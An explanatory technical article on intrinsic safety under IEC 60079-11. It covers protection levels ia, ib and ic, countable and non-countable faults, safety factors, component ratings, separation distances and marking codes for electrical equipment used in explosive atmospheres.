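# Countable faults and protection levels ia, ib and ic in the intrinsic safety standard IEC 60079-11

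## What is intrinsic safety, and where are levels ia, ib and ic used?

Intrinsic safety is a way of building electrical equipment for places where the air may contain flammable gas or dust, such as refineries, mines and grain silos. The designer keeps the energy in the circuit so low that neither a spark nor a hot part can ignite the mixture. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) sets out the rules for this in its standard IEC 60079-11, which defines three levels of protection, ia, ib and ic. The levels differ in how many failures a circuit must remain safe after: roughly two for ia, one for ib and none for ic.

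An explosion needs fuel, oxygen and a source of ignition, and the fuel has to be mixed with air in the right proportion. *ATEX Directives and Ex Equipment* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, gives the range for methane as 5% to 15% by volume. Hydrogen's range is much wider, from 4% to about 76%.

Electrical equipment can ignite such a mixture with a spark or a hot surface. A spark can occur whenever a circuit opens or closes, such as when someone pulls a plug, a wire snaps or two bare conductors touch. A hot enough surface can ignite a gas without any spark. A gas that ignites easily from a spark does not always ignite easily from heat. By Lundteigen's figures, hydrogen needs a spark of only 0.019 millijoules, about a fourteenth of what propane needs, but it needs a surface at 560 °C, compared with 470 °C for propane. An assessor therefore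 has to check sparks and surface temperatures separately.

### Limiting the energy instead of enclosing the equipment

Most other kinds of explosion protection put a barrier between the surrounding gas and a circuit that could ignite it. A flameproof housing (code "Ex d") is strong enough to contain an internal explosion, and lets the burning gas out only through narrow gaps that take the energy out of the flame. Other designs bury the electrical parts in resin or sand, or keep the enclosure slightly pressurized to keep gas out.

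An intrinsically safe circuit is designed so that it cannot ignite explosive gas that reaches it. The definition in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Explosive Atmospheres* (2024), which reproduces the current IEC text without changes, covers both the equipment and the wiring that connects it. The assessor therefore has to assume that somebody may cut, short-circuit or earth the cable while gas is present, and the resulting spark must still be too weak to ignite the gas.

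An intrinsically safe circuit typically delivers only around a watt, which is plenty for a sensor but far too little for a pump motor. Motors, lamps and transformers in the same plant need one of the other protection methods.

### One loop, from the tank to the control room

For example, vapour may surround a pressure sensor on a tank of solvent, so its location is called a hazardous area. Two wires run from the sensor to a control room, where the air is clean. There, a 24 V power supply feeds the sensor and a computer reads its signal. A small box called a barrier sits between the wires and the control-room equipment.

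The sensor is *intrinsically safe apparatus*, meaning that every circuit in it is intrinsically safe while it is in the hazardous area. The barrier is *associated apparatus*. It contains both ordinary and intrinsically safe circuits, and its construction must prevent the ordinary circuits from making the intrinsically safe ones dangerous. In a simple barrier, Zener diodes, which start to conduct above a set voltage, divert any excess to earth. A resistor after them limits the current that can flow towards the tank, and a fuse ahead of them blows before a sustained overload can destroy them.

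The power supply and the computer are neither of these things. They are ordinary equipment, and nobody assesses them for intrinsic safety at all. This is the great convenience of a barrier, and it rests on one promise about the ordinary side, which the standard expresses as a voltage:

- **Um** is the highest voltage that may reach the ordinary terminals without destroying intrinsic safety. It is often 250 V, so that the barrier still protects the tank if mains voltage finds its way onto the 24 V wiring.
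- **Uo**, the maximum output voltage, is the highest peak voltage that can then appear at the intrinsically safe terminals.
- **Io**, the maximum output current, is the highest peak current that anyone can draw from those terminals.

One of the standard's invented example nameplates is for a power supply with Um 250 V, Uo 24 V, Io 150 mA and a maximum output power of 0.9 W. The maximum power is less than 24 V times 150 mA, or 3.6 W, because the supply cannot deliver its full voltage and full current at once. The full voltage appears only when no current flows, and the full current flows only into a short circuit, where the voltage is zero. If a plain resistor limits the current, the output power peaks at 12 V and 75 mA, half of each maximum, which gives 0.9 W.

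The sensor's nameplate lists the corresponding limits on what it can safely receive. Another of the invented plates, for a transducer, allows an input of up to 28 V, 250 mA and 1.3 W. All three figures are above what the power supply can deliver, so the two would be compatible on these measures. The loop's designer must also add up the capacitance and inductance of the sensor and its cable, since these store energy that can be released in a spark, and check the totals against the limits on the power supply's plate. A longer cable can bring the totals up to those limits, so Lundteigen advises redoing the calculation whenever someone replaces the cable or the instrument.

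### Gas groups and ignition limits

The safe energy limit depends on the gas. The standard puts equipment for mines, where the gas is methane, in Group I. Equipment for gases elsewhere falls into Groups IIA, IIB and IIC, ordered from the gases hardest to ignite with a spark to the easiest. Group III is for dust and uses the same spark limits as IIB. The table lists Lundteigen's ignition energies beside the largest short-circuit current that the standard's tables permit at 24 V, with a safety factor of 1.5 already applied.

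| Group | Typical gas | Smallest spark that ignites it (mJ) | Permitted current at 24 V (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Methane | 0.28 | 705 |
| IIA | Propane | 0.26 | 597 |
| IIB | Ethylene | 0.07 | 433 |
| IIC | Hydrogen | 0.019 | 174 |

The current limits fall much more slowly than the ignition energies. The gas group affects the capacitance limits more strongly. At 26 V the tables permit 4.5 microfarads in a methane mine and 0.099 microfarads in hydrogen, about a forty-fifth as much.

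These limits come from experiments with an apparatus described in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Four tungsten wires, each 0.2 mm thick, sweep across a slotted cadmium disc in a chamber of explosive gas, making and breaking the circuit. For group IIC, the chamber holds 21% hydrogen in air. A direct-current circuit passes if the wires complete 400 revolutions, which takes about five minutes, without an ignition. Before and after each series of tests, the laboratory checks that the apparatus is sensitive enough by connecting a reference circuit that should ignite the gas.

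The published curves and tables are based on many such tests, so a designer with a simple circuit can look up the limit instead of testing. The two methods do not always agree, because ignition is probabilistic and the test apparatus varies in sensitivity. According to a note in the standard, a circuit within the limits in the tables may still cause an ignition when tested. Such a circuit may nevertheless be assessed from the tables.

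Designers work to different limits from the ignition energies in the table. The standard's formula for cable inductance, for example, uses 40 microjoules for group IIC, about twice Lundteigen's figure for hydrogen. Presumably the metal contacts absorb part of the energy in a real spark, and the textbook figure is for conditions closer to ideal.

Equipment gets a temperature class from T1 to T6, which sets its maximum surface temperature: 450 °C for T1, 135 °C for T4 and 85 °C for T6. Very small parts may exceed these limits somewhat. In one worked example, a fine copper wire may reach 275 °C and still count as T4. The barrier in the control room needs no temperature class because there is no gas around it to ignite.

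### Zones and equipment protection levels

An instrument surrounded by flammable vapour all year needs better protection than one that might be exposed to a leak once in a decade, so somebody has to map where and how often vapour is likely to be present before anyone chooses equipment. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's national regulator, says in *Hazardous Area Classification and Control of Ignition Sources* that the Dangerous Substances and Explosive Atmospheres Regulations 2002 first made such a study a specific legal duty in Britain.

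Hazardous areas are divided into three zones, and HSE's *Hazardous area classification and Laboratory operations* gives the regulations' definitions. In zone 0 an explosive atmosphere is present continuously or for long periods. In zone 1 it is likely to occur occasionally in normal operation. In zone 2 it is unlikely in normal operation and will not last if it does occur. Lundteigen's rough figures are more than 1,000 hours a year for zone 0, between 10 and 1,000 for zone 1, and under 10 for zone 2. At a petrol station, the inside of the underground tank is zone 0, the space around the pumps and the tank's vent is zone 1, and a narrow area beyond that is zone 2. Dust has a parallel set, zones 20, 21 and 22.

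Zones classify places, and the corresponding grade for equipment is its *equipment protection level*, a two-letter code. The capital letter gives the surroundings: M for mines, G for gas and D for dust. The small letter gives the strength of protection: "a" for very high, "b" for high and "c" for enhanced. For example, protection at level Ga must keep working during rare malfunctions or two independent ones, according to IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2014), a related standard that covers only this level.

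The three levels of intrinsic safety map onto these codes directly.

| Level of protection | Mines | Gas | Dust | Most demanding zone (gas / dust) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ia | Ma | Ga | Da | 0 / 20 |
| ib | Mb | Gb | Db | 1 / 21 |
| ic | none | Gc | Dc | 2 / 22 |

Level ic has no mining equivalent. A design that meets ia also satisfies ib and ic, so ia sensors may be used in zone 1 or 2 as well, and many are. Lundteigen describes ia and ib as the common levels.

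### Reading a marking

All of this ends up on a nameplate, in a code that looks worse than it is. The standard's example for an imaginary paging receiver reads *Ex ia IIC T4 Ga*:

- *Ex*: the equipment has explosion protection.
- *ia*: the protection is intrinsic safety, at the highest of its three levels.
- *IIC*: it is suitable for the most easily ignited gases, including hydrogen and acetylene.
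- *T4*: its surface stays at or below 135 °C.
- *Ga*: its equipment protection level is "very high", for gas, so it may go into zone 0.

The part of a marking in square brackets applies to the circuits leaving the equipment rather than to the equipment itself. A power supply marked *[Ex ia Ga] IIC* is associated apparatus, so its outgoing circuits may enter zone 0, but the power supply must stay outside the hazardous area. A flameproof box marked *Ex db [ia Ga] IIB T6 Gb* may stand in zone 1 and feed an intrinsically safe circuit that runs into zone 0. The final Gb applies to the box and the bracketed Ga to the circuit, so someone who confuses them could install the box in zone 0, where it is not allowed.

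### Who writes the standard, and who certifies to it

IEC subcommittee SC 31G maintains the standard. The current edition, the seventh, is IEC's *Explosive atmospheres* (2023), which was published on 13 January 2023 and replaced the sixth edition of 2011. The IEC expects to keep the text unchanged until 2028, the edition's stability date.

The copy of IEC (2023) sold by Norway's standards body includes a corrigendum from June 2023 and five interpretation sheets dated from May 2024 to September 2025. Interpretation sheets are short official rulings on how to read a clause; IEC's *Interpretation Sheet 4* (2025) is two pages long. A more recent IEC printing lists corrected versions from May and July 2026, but it is still edition 7.

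Separate organisations certify equipment. For the European market, companies called notified bodies examine it against the ATEX equipment directive, one of two EU directives on explosive atmospheres. The IEC has also set up a worldwide scheme called IECEx, and many of the same companies certify under both. Other countries have their own rules, but Lundteigen notes that most of these countries accept equipment designed to the IEC 60079 series, sometimes with an extra label.

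## What must a circuit survive at each level?

Clause 5.2 of the standard gives a short list of cases for each protection level (ia, ib and ic). For each case, an assessor assumes that certain parts of the circuit have failed, works out the strongest spark and the hottest surface that could result, and compares both with the limits for the gas.

A *countable fault* is the failure of a part that meets the standard's construction rules, and the assessor assumes at most two of these at a time. A *non-countable fault* is the failure of a part that does not meet those rules, and the assessor assumes whichever combination of these gives the worst result. A designer therefore cannot rely on a resistor that does not meet the rules to limit current, because the assessor will assume it has shorted if that would raise the current.

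The table follows the Bureau of Indian Standards text. Each number is the safety factor for sparks, the margin by which the circuit must stay below the ignition limit.

| Faults assumed | ia | ib | ic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Worst non-countable faults | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| One countable fault, plus worst non-countable faults | 1.5 | 1.5 | not required |
| Two countable faults, plus worst non-countable faults | 1.0 | not required | not required |

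The six interpretation sheets in the IEC's July 2026 printing do not change these cases, and the IEC's *Corrigendum 2* (2026) concerns a method for checking power sources against ignition curves.

The assessor looks for the worst faults separately for each row. If the worst single fault is a shorted diode, the worst pair of faults need not include that diode. The last row does not apply if the circuit contains only one possible countable fault.

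The first three rows for level ia are identical to those for ib. The fourth adds a second countable fault, with a smaller safety factor. For a plain resistive circuit at 23.5 V in hydrogen, the standard gives 275 mA as the smallest igniting current. A factor of 1.5 limits the circuit to 183 mA, and a factor of 1.0 limits it to 275 mA. An ia circuit that could deliver 200 mA after two countable faults would pass the fourth row. But if it could already deliver 200 mA after one, it would fail, even if the second fault did not increase the current.

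### Applying a factor of 1.5

The factor multiplies whichever quantity makes the spark dangerous. This is the current in a circuit with only resistance or with an inductor, such as a relay coil, and the voltage in a circuit with a capacitor. For a resistive circuit, the assessor may raise the voltage instead, which is more cautious.

A safety factor of 1.5 on current or voltage is a factor of 2.25 on energy, because the energy stored in an inductor rises with the square of the current and the energy in a capacitor with the square of the voltage. The standard's formula for the permitted ratio of inductance to resistance in a cable reflects this. When the safety factor drops from 1.5 to 1.0, the permitted ratio becomes 2.25 times as high.

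On paper, the assessor multiplies the current or voltage and looks up the result, or uses table columns that already include the factor. In a laboratory, the tester lowers the limiting resistance until the current is 1.5 times the value under assessment. If that is impractical, the tester raises the voltage.

When both are awkward for a circuit, the laboratory can keep the circuit as it is and change the gas mixture. The table gives the current at which a standard calibration circuit, 24 V feeding a 95 millihenry coil, should ignite each mixture.

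| Group | Mixture for a factor of 1.0 | Igniting current (mA) | Mixture for a factor of 1.5 | Igniting current (mA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 8.3% methane in air | 110 | 52% hydrogen in air | 73 |
| IIA | 5.25% propane in air | 100 | 48% hydrogen in air | 66 |
| IIB | 7.8% ethylene in air | 65 | 38% hydrogen in air | 43 |
| IIC | 21% hydrogen in air | 30 | 30% hydrogen, 53% air, 17% added oxygen | 20 |

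Each mixture on the right ignites at about two-thirds of the current needed on the left, so an unmodified circuit is tested with the same margin. A test for a methane mine can therefore use a mixture without methane. Under the IEC's June 2023 corrigendum, raising the current or voltage is the preferred method. According to the standard, the methods are not exactly equivalent, but all are acceptable.

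For surface temperature, however, the factor on voltage and power is 1.0 at every level, so the assessor calculates the temperature the faulty circuit would actually reach.

### The most onerous condition

Every row of the first table applies under what the standard calls the most onerous conditions. The assessor looks for the worst combination of circumstances around the circuit, and none of them uses up a fault:

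- **Supply.** Any voltage up to Um may be on the ordinary terminals. Intrinsically safe terminals may receive any voltage, current or power up to the maximum inputs on the nameplate.
- **Load.** Somebody may connect anything to the intrinsically safe terminals, or leave them open, short them or earth them. The load may include the largest capacitance or inductance that the nameplate permits, though the assessor normally applies these one at a time.
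- **Temperature.** The equipment may be anywhere in its service range.
- **Tolerance.** Every part may be at the unhelpful end of its manufacturing spread. A Zener diode sold as 10 V plus 10% counts as 11 V, and a current-limiting resistor counts at its lowest resistance.

The words "up to" matter in the first of these, because the highest voltage is not always the worst. In the barrier between the tank and the control room, 250 V would blow the fuse almost at once, but a much lower voltage might leave the fuse intact and keep heating the diodes.

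Under the supply condition, a failure outside the barrier that puts mains voltage on its ordinary terminals does not count towards the barrier's faults, provided the voltage is within Um. An ia barrier must remain safe with that voltage applied and with two countable faults of its own.

The standard allows one relaxation, for terminals that connect only to extra-low-voltage equipment designed to prevent electric shock. Its example is a serial data port with a Um of 250 V but at most 6 V between any two of its pins. The assessor applies 6 V between the pins, and 250 V between the port as a whole and the circuits insulated from it. The certificate must then carry an "X" after its number and state what the user may plug in, so part of the safety case depends on somebody reading it.

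When evaluating temperature, the assessor includes heat from neighbouring parts that carry the same fault current, but can normally ignore heat from an independent fault elsewhere in the equipment. Spark tests at room temperature are valid for service temperatures from −60 °C to 100 °C with no extra margin.

The spark does not count as a fault either. The assessor first applies the faults, then assumes a spark wherever gas could reach a point at which the circuit makes or breaks. These points are switches, plugs, the terminals for the field wiring and, for ia and ib, any connection or gap that the assumed faults have broken or bridged. The assessor need not assume a spark inside suitable resin or inside the barrier in the control room, since no gas gets there.

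An ia loop must not ignite hydrogen even if a technician cuts the cable while two parts that meet the standard's requirements have failed, every part that doesn't meet them has failed in the most dangerous way, and mains voltage is on wires not meant to carry it.

### Consequences and frozen faults

Two further rules determine what "one fault" means.

A fault and everything it causes count as one fault. If a shorted diode sends so much current through a resistor that the resistor burns out, the assessor counts both failures as one countable fault, and an ia circuit must still survive another. Without this rule, one fault that caused a second failure could use up both countable faults, and the circuit would get an easier assessment than one whose first fault caused no further damage.

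A broken wire is treated differently. At ia and ib, if a connection comes loose and is free to move, a short circuit to anything within its reach is an additional countable fault, even though the break has to happen first. This is presumably because a loose end only might touch something, whereas an overloaded resistor will burn out. The break and the short circuit together use up both faults in an ia circuit, while in an ib circuit the assessor applies only the break.

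The second rule is that a fault does not change during a scenario. If the assessor shorts a part, it stays shorted, and the assessor can examine it as an open circuit only in a separate scenario. The rule applies even to integrated circuits, where a failure may join or disconnect the external pins in any combination. A second fault elsewhere cannot change that combination.

Real parts are less tidy. A semiconductor can fail short and then burn open, and a cracked joint can make and break contact as it vibrates. But the static rule keeps the assessment manageable, because the assessor has to examine a finite collection of frozen circuits and can ignore the order and timing of the failures. With *n* possible countable faults, the number of sets containing at most two is

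1 + *n* + *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Fifty possible countable faults give 1,276 sets of up to two, before the assessor adds the worst non-countable faults to each. A competent assessor can quickly dismiss most of these sets. The count would not be this simple if a part could change its failure mode halfway through.

### Level ic after a fault

People often summarise ic as "safe in normal operation only". This has some official basis in a 2016 IEC interpretation sheet for the previous edition, which gives the requirement as a safety factor of 1.0 "with no fault condition".

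The summary was incomplete even then. The same sheet treats opening, shorting and earthing the field terminals as normal operation, which is more than most people would mean by the phrase. It also requires the assessor to short any gap between conductors that is narrower than the standard allows, if the short could impair intrinsic safety.

The 2023 edition calls such a short a non-countable fault. According to its notes on the changes, this should change only the terminology, though it could alter how some assessments are done. The 2011 edition, according to the same notes, did not explain what to do when the short overloads another part. The assessor must now assume that a part fails as well if the short pushes it beyond its manufacturer's rating.

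If two copper tracks on an ic circuit board run too close together, the assessor treats them as connected. If that connection overloads a diode, the assessor also treats the diode as shorted or open, whichever is worse. The circuit must still not produce a spark that can ignite the gas.

When assessing heating, the assessor applies no faults to an ic circuit, so a short could push a surface past its temperature class without affecting compliance. The standard instead requires ic circuits to stay 5 or 10 °C below the limit in normal operation. At ia and ib, where the assessment does include faults, the standard waives this margin for small parts that qualify for higher temperature limits.

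This split also appears in the nameplate ratings. On an ic power supply, the maximum output voltage Uo and current Io allow for non-countable faults, but the maximum output power is the value for a circuit without faults. On an ia supply, all three ratings allow for faults.

The history of ic helps explain the mixture. It began as a lighter type of protection in another standard, under the code nL, and moved into IEC 60079-11 with the fifth edition. According to the 2016 sheet, the move was not meant to change the requirements substantially. Both wordings will be in use for a while, because the previous British edition is due to be withdrawn on 31 December 2027, according to the British Standards Institution's copy.

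A better short description is that an ic circuit is safe in normal operation and, for sparks only, after any non-countable faults.

### The requirement as a formula

The spark requirement for all three levels fits on one line:

*f* × *S*(*C*, *N*, *x*) ≤ *L*(*x*)

The symbols have these meanings:

- *C* is a set of countable faults, with at most two members for ia, one for ib and none for ic.
- *N* is a set of non-countable faults, of any size.
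- *x* is a choice of supply, load, temperature, part values and place for the spark.
- *S* is the severity of the resulting circuit: its current if it is resistive or inductive, or its voltage if it is capacitive.
- *L* is the ignition limit for that kind of circuit in the chosen gas group.
- *f* is the safety factor. It is 1.5 for ia and ib, except that it falls to 1.0 for ia when *C* has two members. For ic it is always 1.0.

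The inequality must hold for every permitted combination of *C*, *N* and *x*, and a single exception fails the design, however unlikely it is. For example, an ia circuit fails if a pair of faults violates the inequality, even if those faults might coincide only once in a thousand years.

Ignition is probabilistic, so the limit *L* is less sharp than it looks in the formula. This hardly matters when *f* is 1.5. It matters more for ic, and for ia after two countable faults, because the circuit may then be exactly at *L*.

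For heat, the corresponding requirement is *T*(*C*, *N*, *x*) ≤ *T*max, where *T* is the temperature of the hottest surface that the gas can touch and *T*max is the limit for that surface. For ia and ib, the permitted faults are unchanged, but for ic both *C* and *N* are empty.

Some failures belong to neither set because the standard treats certain parts as *infallible* against them. For example, the assessor never applies a short-circuit failure to a resistor of an approved type.

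## Which failures count, and which are assumed to happen anyway?

Whether a fault is countable depends on how the failed part is built, not on how dangerous the failure is. Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, gives the official definitions in its entries *countable fault* (2020) and *non-countable fault* (2020). The 2011 edition of IEC 60079-11 defined both terms itself, but the 2023 edition leaves the definitions to IEC 60079-0, the part of the series that covers every type of explosion protection.

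"Fault" also has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. Electropedia's *fault, &lt;intrinsic safety "i"&gt;* (2020) limits it to defects in the components, separations, insulation or connections that a circuit's intrinsic safety depends on. A pressure sensor that reads 10% too high is defective but has no fault in this sense.

A worse-built part is assessed more strictly, because its failures are "non-countable" and do not use up the fault allowance. The names mislead newcomers, since "non-countable" sounds like "negligible".

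Suppose an ib circuit uses two Zener diodes in parallel to hold its output at 10 V. If both diodes meet the rules, the assessor may disconnect only one, and the other still limits the voltage. If neither does, the assessor can disconnect both and still apply a countable fault elsewhere. Adding more non-compliant diodes doesn't help, because the assessor can disconnect any number of them. This is harsh but defensible, since the same overload could make them all fail.

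The rule also saves work. Twenty substandard parts that could each be intact, open or shorted have 3²⁰ possible states, or about 3.5 billion. But the assessor can usually treat all twenty as one block and consider only their worst combined effect. If the circuit outside the block stays safe, nobody has to examine the parts inside it individually. The manufacturer can then spend its money on the few parts that protect the rest of the circuit from the block, and use cheaper parts inside it.

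### The two-thirds rule

At levels ia and ib, whether a component's failure is countable depends mostly on how close the component runs to its rated limits. The Bureau of Indian Standards text limits a part on which intrinsic safety depends to two-thirds of the maximum voltage, current and power specified by its manufacturer. If the part stays within that limit and meets the construction rules for its type, its failure is countable. Otherwise, its failure is normally non-countable.

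The assessor checks the ratio under the worst conditions for the level, including faults elsewhere in the circuit, but with the part itself still working. This can require a much higher rating than normal operation would suggest. Suppose a 160-ohm resistor limits a 24 V supply to 150 mA. At a typical signal of 20 mA, the resistor dissipates 0.064 W. But a short across the output terminals would put the full 24 V across the resistor and raise its power to 3.6 W, so it must be rated for at least one and a half times that, or 5.4 W.

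A 5 W resistor in the same place would run at 72% of its rating. It would hardly be more likely to fail than the 5.4 W one, but the assessor would treat it differently. The assessor assumes that the 5.4 W resistor can fail only by going open, which is a countable fault. The 5 W resistor is assumed to be able to fail short as well, which doesn't add to the fault count and leaves nothing to limit the current. Any fixed threshold has this drawback, but two assessors with the same data sheet should reach the same answer.

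Many parts can handle less power when they are hot, so the assessor applies their ratings at the temperature next to the part and takes account of how it is mounted. A semiconductor on a circuit board may run at no more than two-thirds of the power that would bring its internal junction to the maximum permitted temperature. For example, if the junction may reach 150 °C, the surroundings are at 60 °C and each watt heats the junction by 75 °C, then 1.2 W would bring it to the maximum and the part may run at up to 0.8 W.

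The two-thirds limit does not always apply to all three quantities. A 10 V Zener diode limits voltage by conducting at about 10 V, so it can hardly be kept to two-thirds of that. The limit applies instead to its power, which the diode cannot limit itself. For an inductor the limit applies only to current, and for a capacitor only to voltage.

For resistors, the voltage rating is that of the whole product series, which avoids applying the margin twice. A 160-ohm resistor rated at 5.4 W reaches full power at about 29 V. If the assessor took 29 V as its voltage rating, the two-thirds limit would be under 20 V, and the resistor would fail the assessment at 24 V even though its power was within limits.

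Level ic is more lenient. Parts may run at their full rated voltage and current. Their power is limited to two-thirds of the rating in normal operation but may reach the full rating after non-countable faults. These limits apply to fewer parts, namely those that determine the voltage or current used in the spark assessment or marked on the nameplate, those that protect such parts, and those that guard against a reversed supply. If an ic part stays within its manufacturer's rating, the assessor normally need not consider its failure.

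### How each kind of part may fail

The table shows how parts that meet the rules may fail at ia and ib. "Never" means that the assessor never applies the failure.

| Part | Margin of 1.5 on | Open circuit | Short circuit | Change of value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistor | Voltage, current, power | Countable | Never | Never outside its tolerance |
| Capacitor | Voltage | Countable | Countable* | Countable if capacitance falls, never if it rises |
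| Inductor | Current | Countable | Countable* | Countable if inductance or resistance* falls |
| Semiconductor | Voltage, current, power | Countable | Countable | Other faults countable |

\* *Never, if the part meets further rules on spacing (for capacitors) or winding insulation (for inductors).*

The resistor's row matters most. A series resistor is the simplest way to limit current, but it couldn't be relied on if it could fail short. Because an approved resistor is assumed never to do so, a single one can limit the current in an ia circuit, whatever else fails. If it fails open, it normally stops the current.

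An open resistor can still be dangerous elsewhere. Many voltage regulators use a pair of resistors to sense their output. If one fails open, the regulator can read its output as too low and raise the voltage. The assessor has to check for this at ia and ib.

In the 2023 edition, a resistor qualifies for this row only if it is a film resistor, a wire-wound resistor that cannot unwind if its wire breaks, or a printed resistor under a suitable coating or resin. The failure of a carbon-composition resistor, an older design with a solid carbon body, is therefore non-countable even if the resistor runs far below its rating.

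The assessor assumes more kinds of failure in parts that do not meet the standard's requirements. A substandard resistor or the winding of a substandard inductor may go open, short or take any resistance in between. A substandard capacitor may go open, short or lose any amount of capacitance. But the assessor does not assume that a substandard capacitor gains capacitance or that a substandard inductor gains inductance. This exclusion makes the designer's job easier, because extra capacitance or inductance could store more energy for a spark to release.

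Some failures are never classed as countable. A transformer or relay often has to keep an intrinsically safe circuit electrically separate from an ordinary one. The insulation between the two sides is assumed never to fail if the part meets the standard's rules, and otherwise its failure is non-countable. The previous edition had a middle category for the gap between a relay's coil and its contacts, which the current edition removes. A short circuit of a single battery cell is also non-countable.

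Surface temperature assessment is another exception. At ia and ib, the assessor normally assumes that a semiconductor fails in whatever way makes it hottest, and this fault is non-countable however good the part is. A transducer with a nameplate input limit of 1.3 W might therefore dissipate all of it in one tiny chip.

The usual remedy is a resistor in front of the chip. With a voltage *U* and a series resistance *R*, the chip can receive at most

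*P* = *U*²/4*R*,

which happens when the chip's own resistance equals *R*. At 28 V, a 500-ohm resistor limits the chip to 0.39 W.

The assessment is less strict for simple semiconductors that meet the rating rules. The assessor considers a diode only for the heat it can produce while conducting. A transistor may fail open or short, or another fault may leave it partly switched on, which can be its hottest state. The allowance for transistors is new in the 2023 edition. A May 2024 interpretation sheet from the IEC adds that the temperature inside a sealed semiconductor does not matter for ignition, because the gas cannot get inside.

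### Gaps between conductors

A stray drop of solder or damp dirt can connect two conductors that are too close together. The standard therefore sorts separations much as it sorts components, but by distance instead of rating. It treats a separation as failing only to a short circuit, so the assessor need not consider a film of dirt that conducts slightly.

The Bureau of Indian Standards text lists the required distances by voltage. At 30 V, the required distance through air for ia and ib is 2.0 mm, and a gap at least that wide is assumed not to fail. Failure of a narrower gap is a countable fault if the gap is at least one-third of the required distance, and a non-countable fault if it is smaller. Level ic has a shorter required distance, 0.8 mm, and no countable category.

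| Air gap at 30 V | ia and ib | ic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 mm or more | Never fails | Never fails |
| 0.8 mm to just under 2.0 mm | Countable | Never fails |
| 0.67 mm to just under 0.8 mm | Countable | Non-countable |
| Under 0.67 mm | Non-countable | Non-countable |

Manufacturing tolerances may reduce a distance by up to 10% or 1 mm, whichever is smaller, so a nominal 2.0 mm gap may be 1.8 mm wide on a finished product and still count as 2.0 mm.

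The distance also depends on what lies between the conductors. The next table gives the distances at which a separation never fails at ia and ib. The 375 V column applies to 250 V mains, whose voltage peaks at about 354 V.

| Between the conductors | 30 V (mm) | 375 V (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| An exposed insulating surface | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| A surface under a sealed coating | 0.7 | 3.3 |
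| Casting resin | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Solid insulation | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At mains voltage, conductors must be farther apart across an exposed surface than through air, because dirt and moisture can settle on the surface and form a conducting path. Coating the surface reduces the required distance to about a third.

If the two conductors belong to circuits that are isolated from each other, the assessor assumes that the circuits touch at one point and calculates the highest voltage that could then appear across the gap, which can be the sum of the two circuits' voltages. The assessor ignores a voltage that is less than a fifth of the other, so a 24 V circuit adds nothing to a mains circuit beside it.

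A film resistor never fails short under the rules for components, but it can still be bypassed if the gap between its solder pads fails. With 30 V across the resistor, a 1 mm gap can fail as a countable fault. At ia and ib, the designer can avoid this by fitting a longer resistor or coating the board. Under a coating, 0.7 mm is enough, so the 1 mm gap would never fail.

#### Reduced distances

Another table gives reduced distances for cleaner conditions. The standard distances generally require only an enclosure that keeps fingers out. To use the reduced distances, the manufacturer must either keep dust and water away from the gap with a better enclosure, a coating, resin or solid insulation, or restrict a fixed installation to a clean environment.

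For a circuit of up to 32 V, the reduced distance through air is 0.5 mm if the circuit is exposed to the full surges of the mains, and 0.2 mm if it is not. The countable range starts at half the required distance instead of a third. If the required distance is 0.5 mm, the failure of a gap of 0.25 mm or more is a countable fault, and the failure of a smaller gap is a non-countable fault.

A 0.5 mm air gap at 30 V is therefore assumed to fail as a non-countable fault under the standard distances, but never to fail under the reduced ones, which apply where the air is cleaner. The threshold of one-half is presumably stricter because the reduced distances contain less margin.

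Level ic has its own reduced distances. Under the same cleaner conditions, a circuit of up to 60 V AC or 85 V DC needs only the spacing that general industrial standards require.

#### Gaps in several pieces

A separation often combines materials, such as air and solid insulation. The assessor converts the thickness of each material to a percentage of the distance that material would need on its own, then adds the percentages. At 30 V, 1.0 mm of air and 0.25 mm of solid insulation each provide 50%, so the assessor assumes that together they never fail.

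When a separation is made up of several pieces, levels ia and ib count only pieces that are at least one-third of the required standard distance. Four air gaps of 0.5 mm therefore don't satisfy a 2 mm requirement, because each is only 25% of it and none is counted. With the reduced distances, a piece must be at least half the required distance and at least 0.2 mm to count.

Suppose an unconnected strip of copper lies midway between two tracks, with a 1.0 mm gap on each side. Each gap alone falls in the countable range, so at ia two countable faults could bridge both gaps and join the tracks. The standard rules this out by letting the assessor short either gap but not both, so the tracks remain separated.

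### Wires, tracks and connectors

At ia and ib, the assessor treats a break in a wire, connector or circuit-board track as a countable fault if published data show that the connection can carry the maximum current, and as a non-countable fault otherwise. This condition, new in the 2023 edition, is looser than the rule for components because a connection doesn't need a two-thirds margin.

Broken connections often make a circuit safer by cutting off its power. But if the track to a Zener diode breaks, the diode can no longer limit the voltage, just as if the diode itself had failed open. Where safety depends on a connection to earth, that connection has to be one that never fails, rather than one whose failure is a countable fault.

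Some connections qualify as infallible because of their construction, for example by having spare conductors in parallel, and the assessor never assumes that these break. Insulation on a wire still counts in full if the conductor inside it breaks, provided the insulation is thick enough to qualify as solid insulation. When two insulated wires touch, their insulation thicknesses add up, so 0.25 mm on each wire provides the 0.5 mm needed at 30 V.

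At every level of protection, if a connector can come completely apart, the circuit must stay safe with it unplugged. Unplugging it does not count as a fault. At ic, the assessor does not consider broken connections, provided each connection can carry the largest current in normal operation.

### Integrated circuits

A resistor can fail in only a few ways, but an integrated circuit may have dozens of pins, and its insides are too small and complicated for an assessor to check. At levels ia and ib, the assessor therefore assumes that a failed chip may connect or disconnect its external pins in any combination. This is one countable fault, however many pins are involved, if the chip meets the rating rules, and a non-countable fault if it does not.

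There are 4,140 ways to sort the pins of an eight-pin chip into connected groups, and about 191 million for a 14-pin chip. The assessor looks for the connections that would do the most damage, such as one from the highest voltage on the board to the wire that leads into the gas, rather than checking every combination.

A failed chip can also connect parts that were separate. Suppose three 0.047-microfarad capacitors are connected to different pins. If the chip joins them in parallel, they act as one capacitor of 0.141 microfarads. That exceeds the limit of 0.099 microfarads at 26 V in hydrogen, although each capacitor alone is within it.

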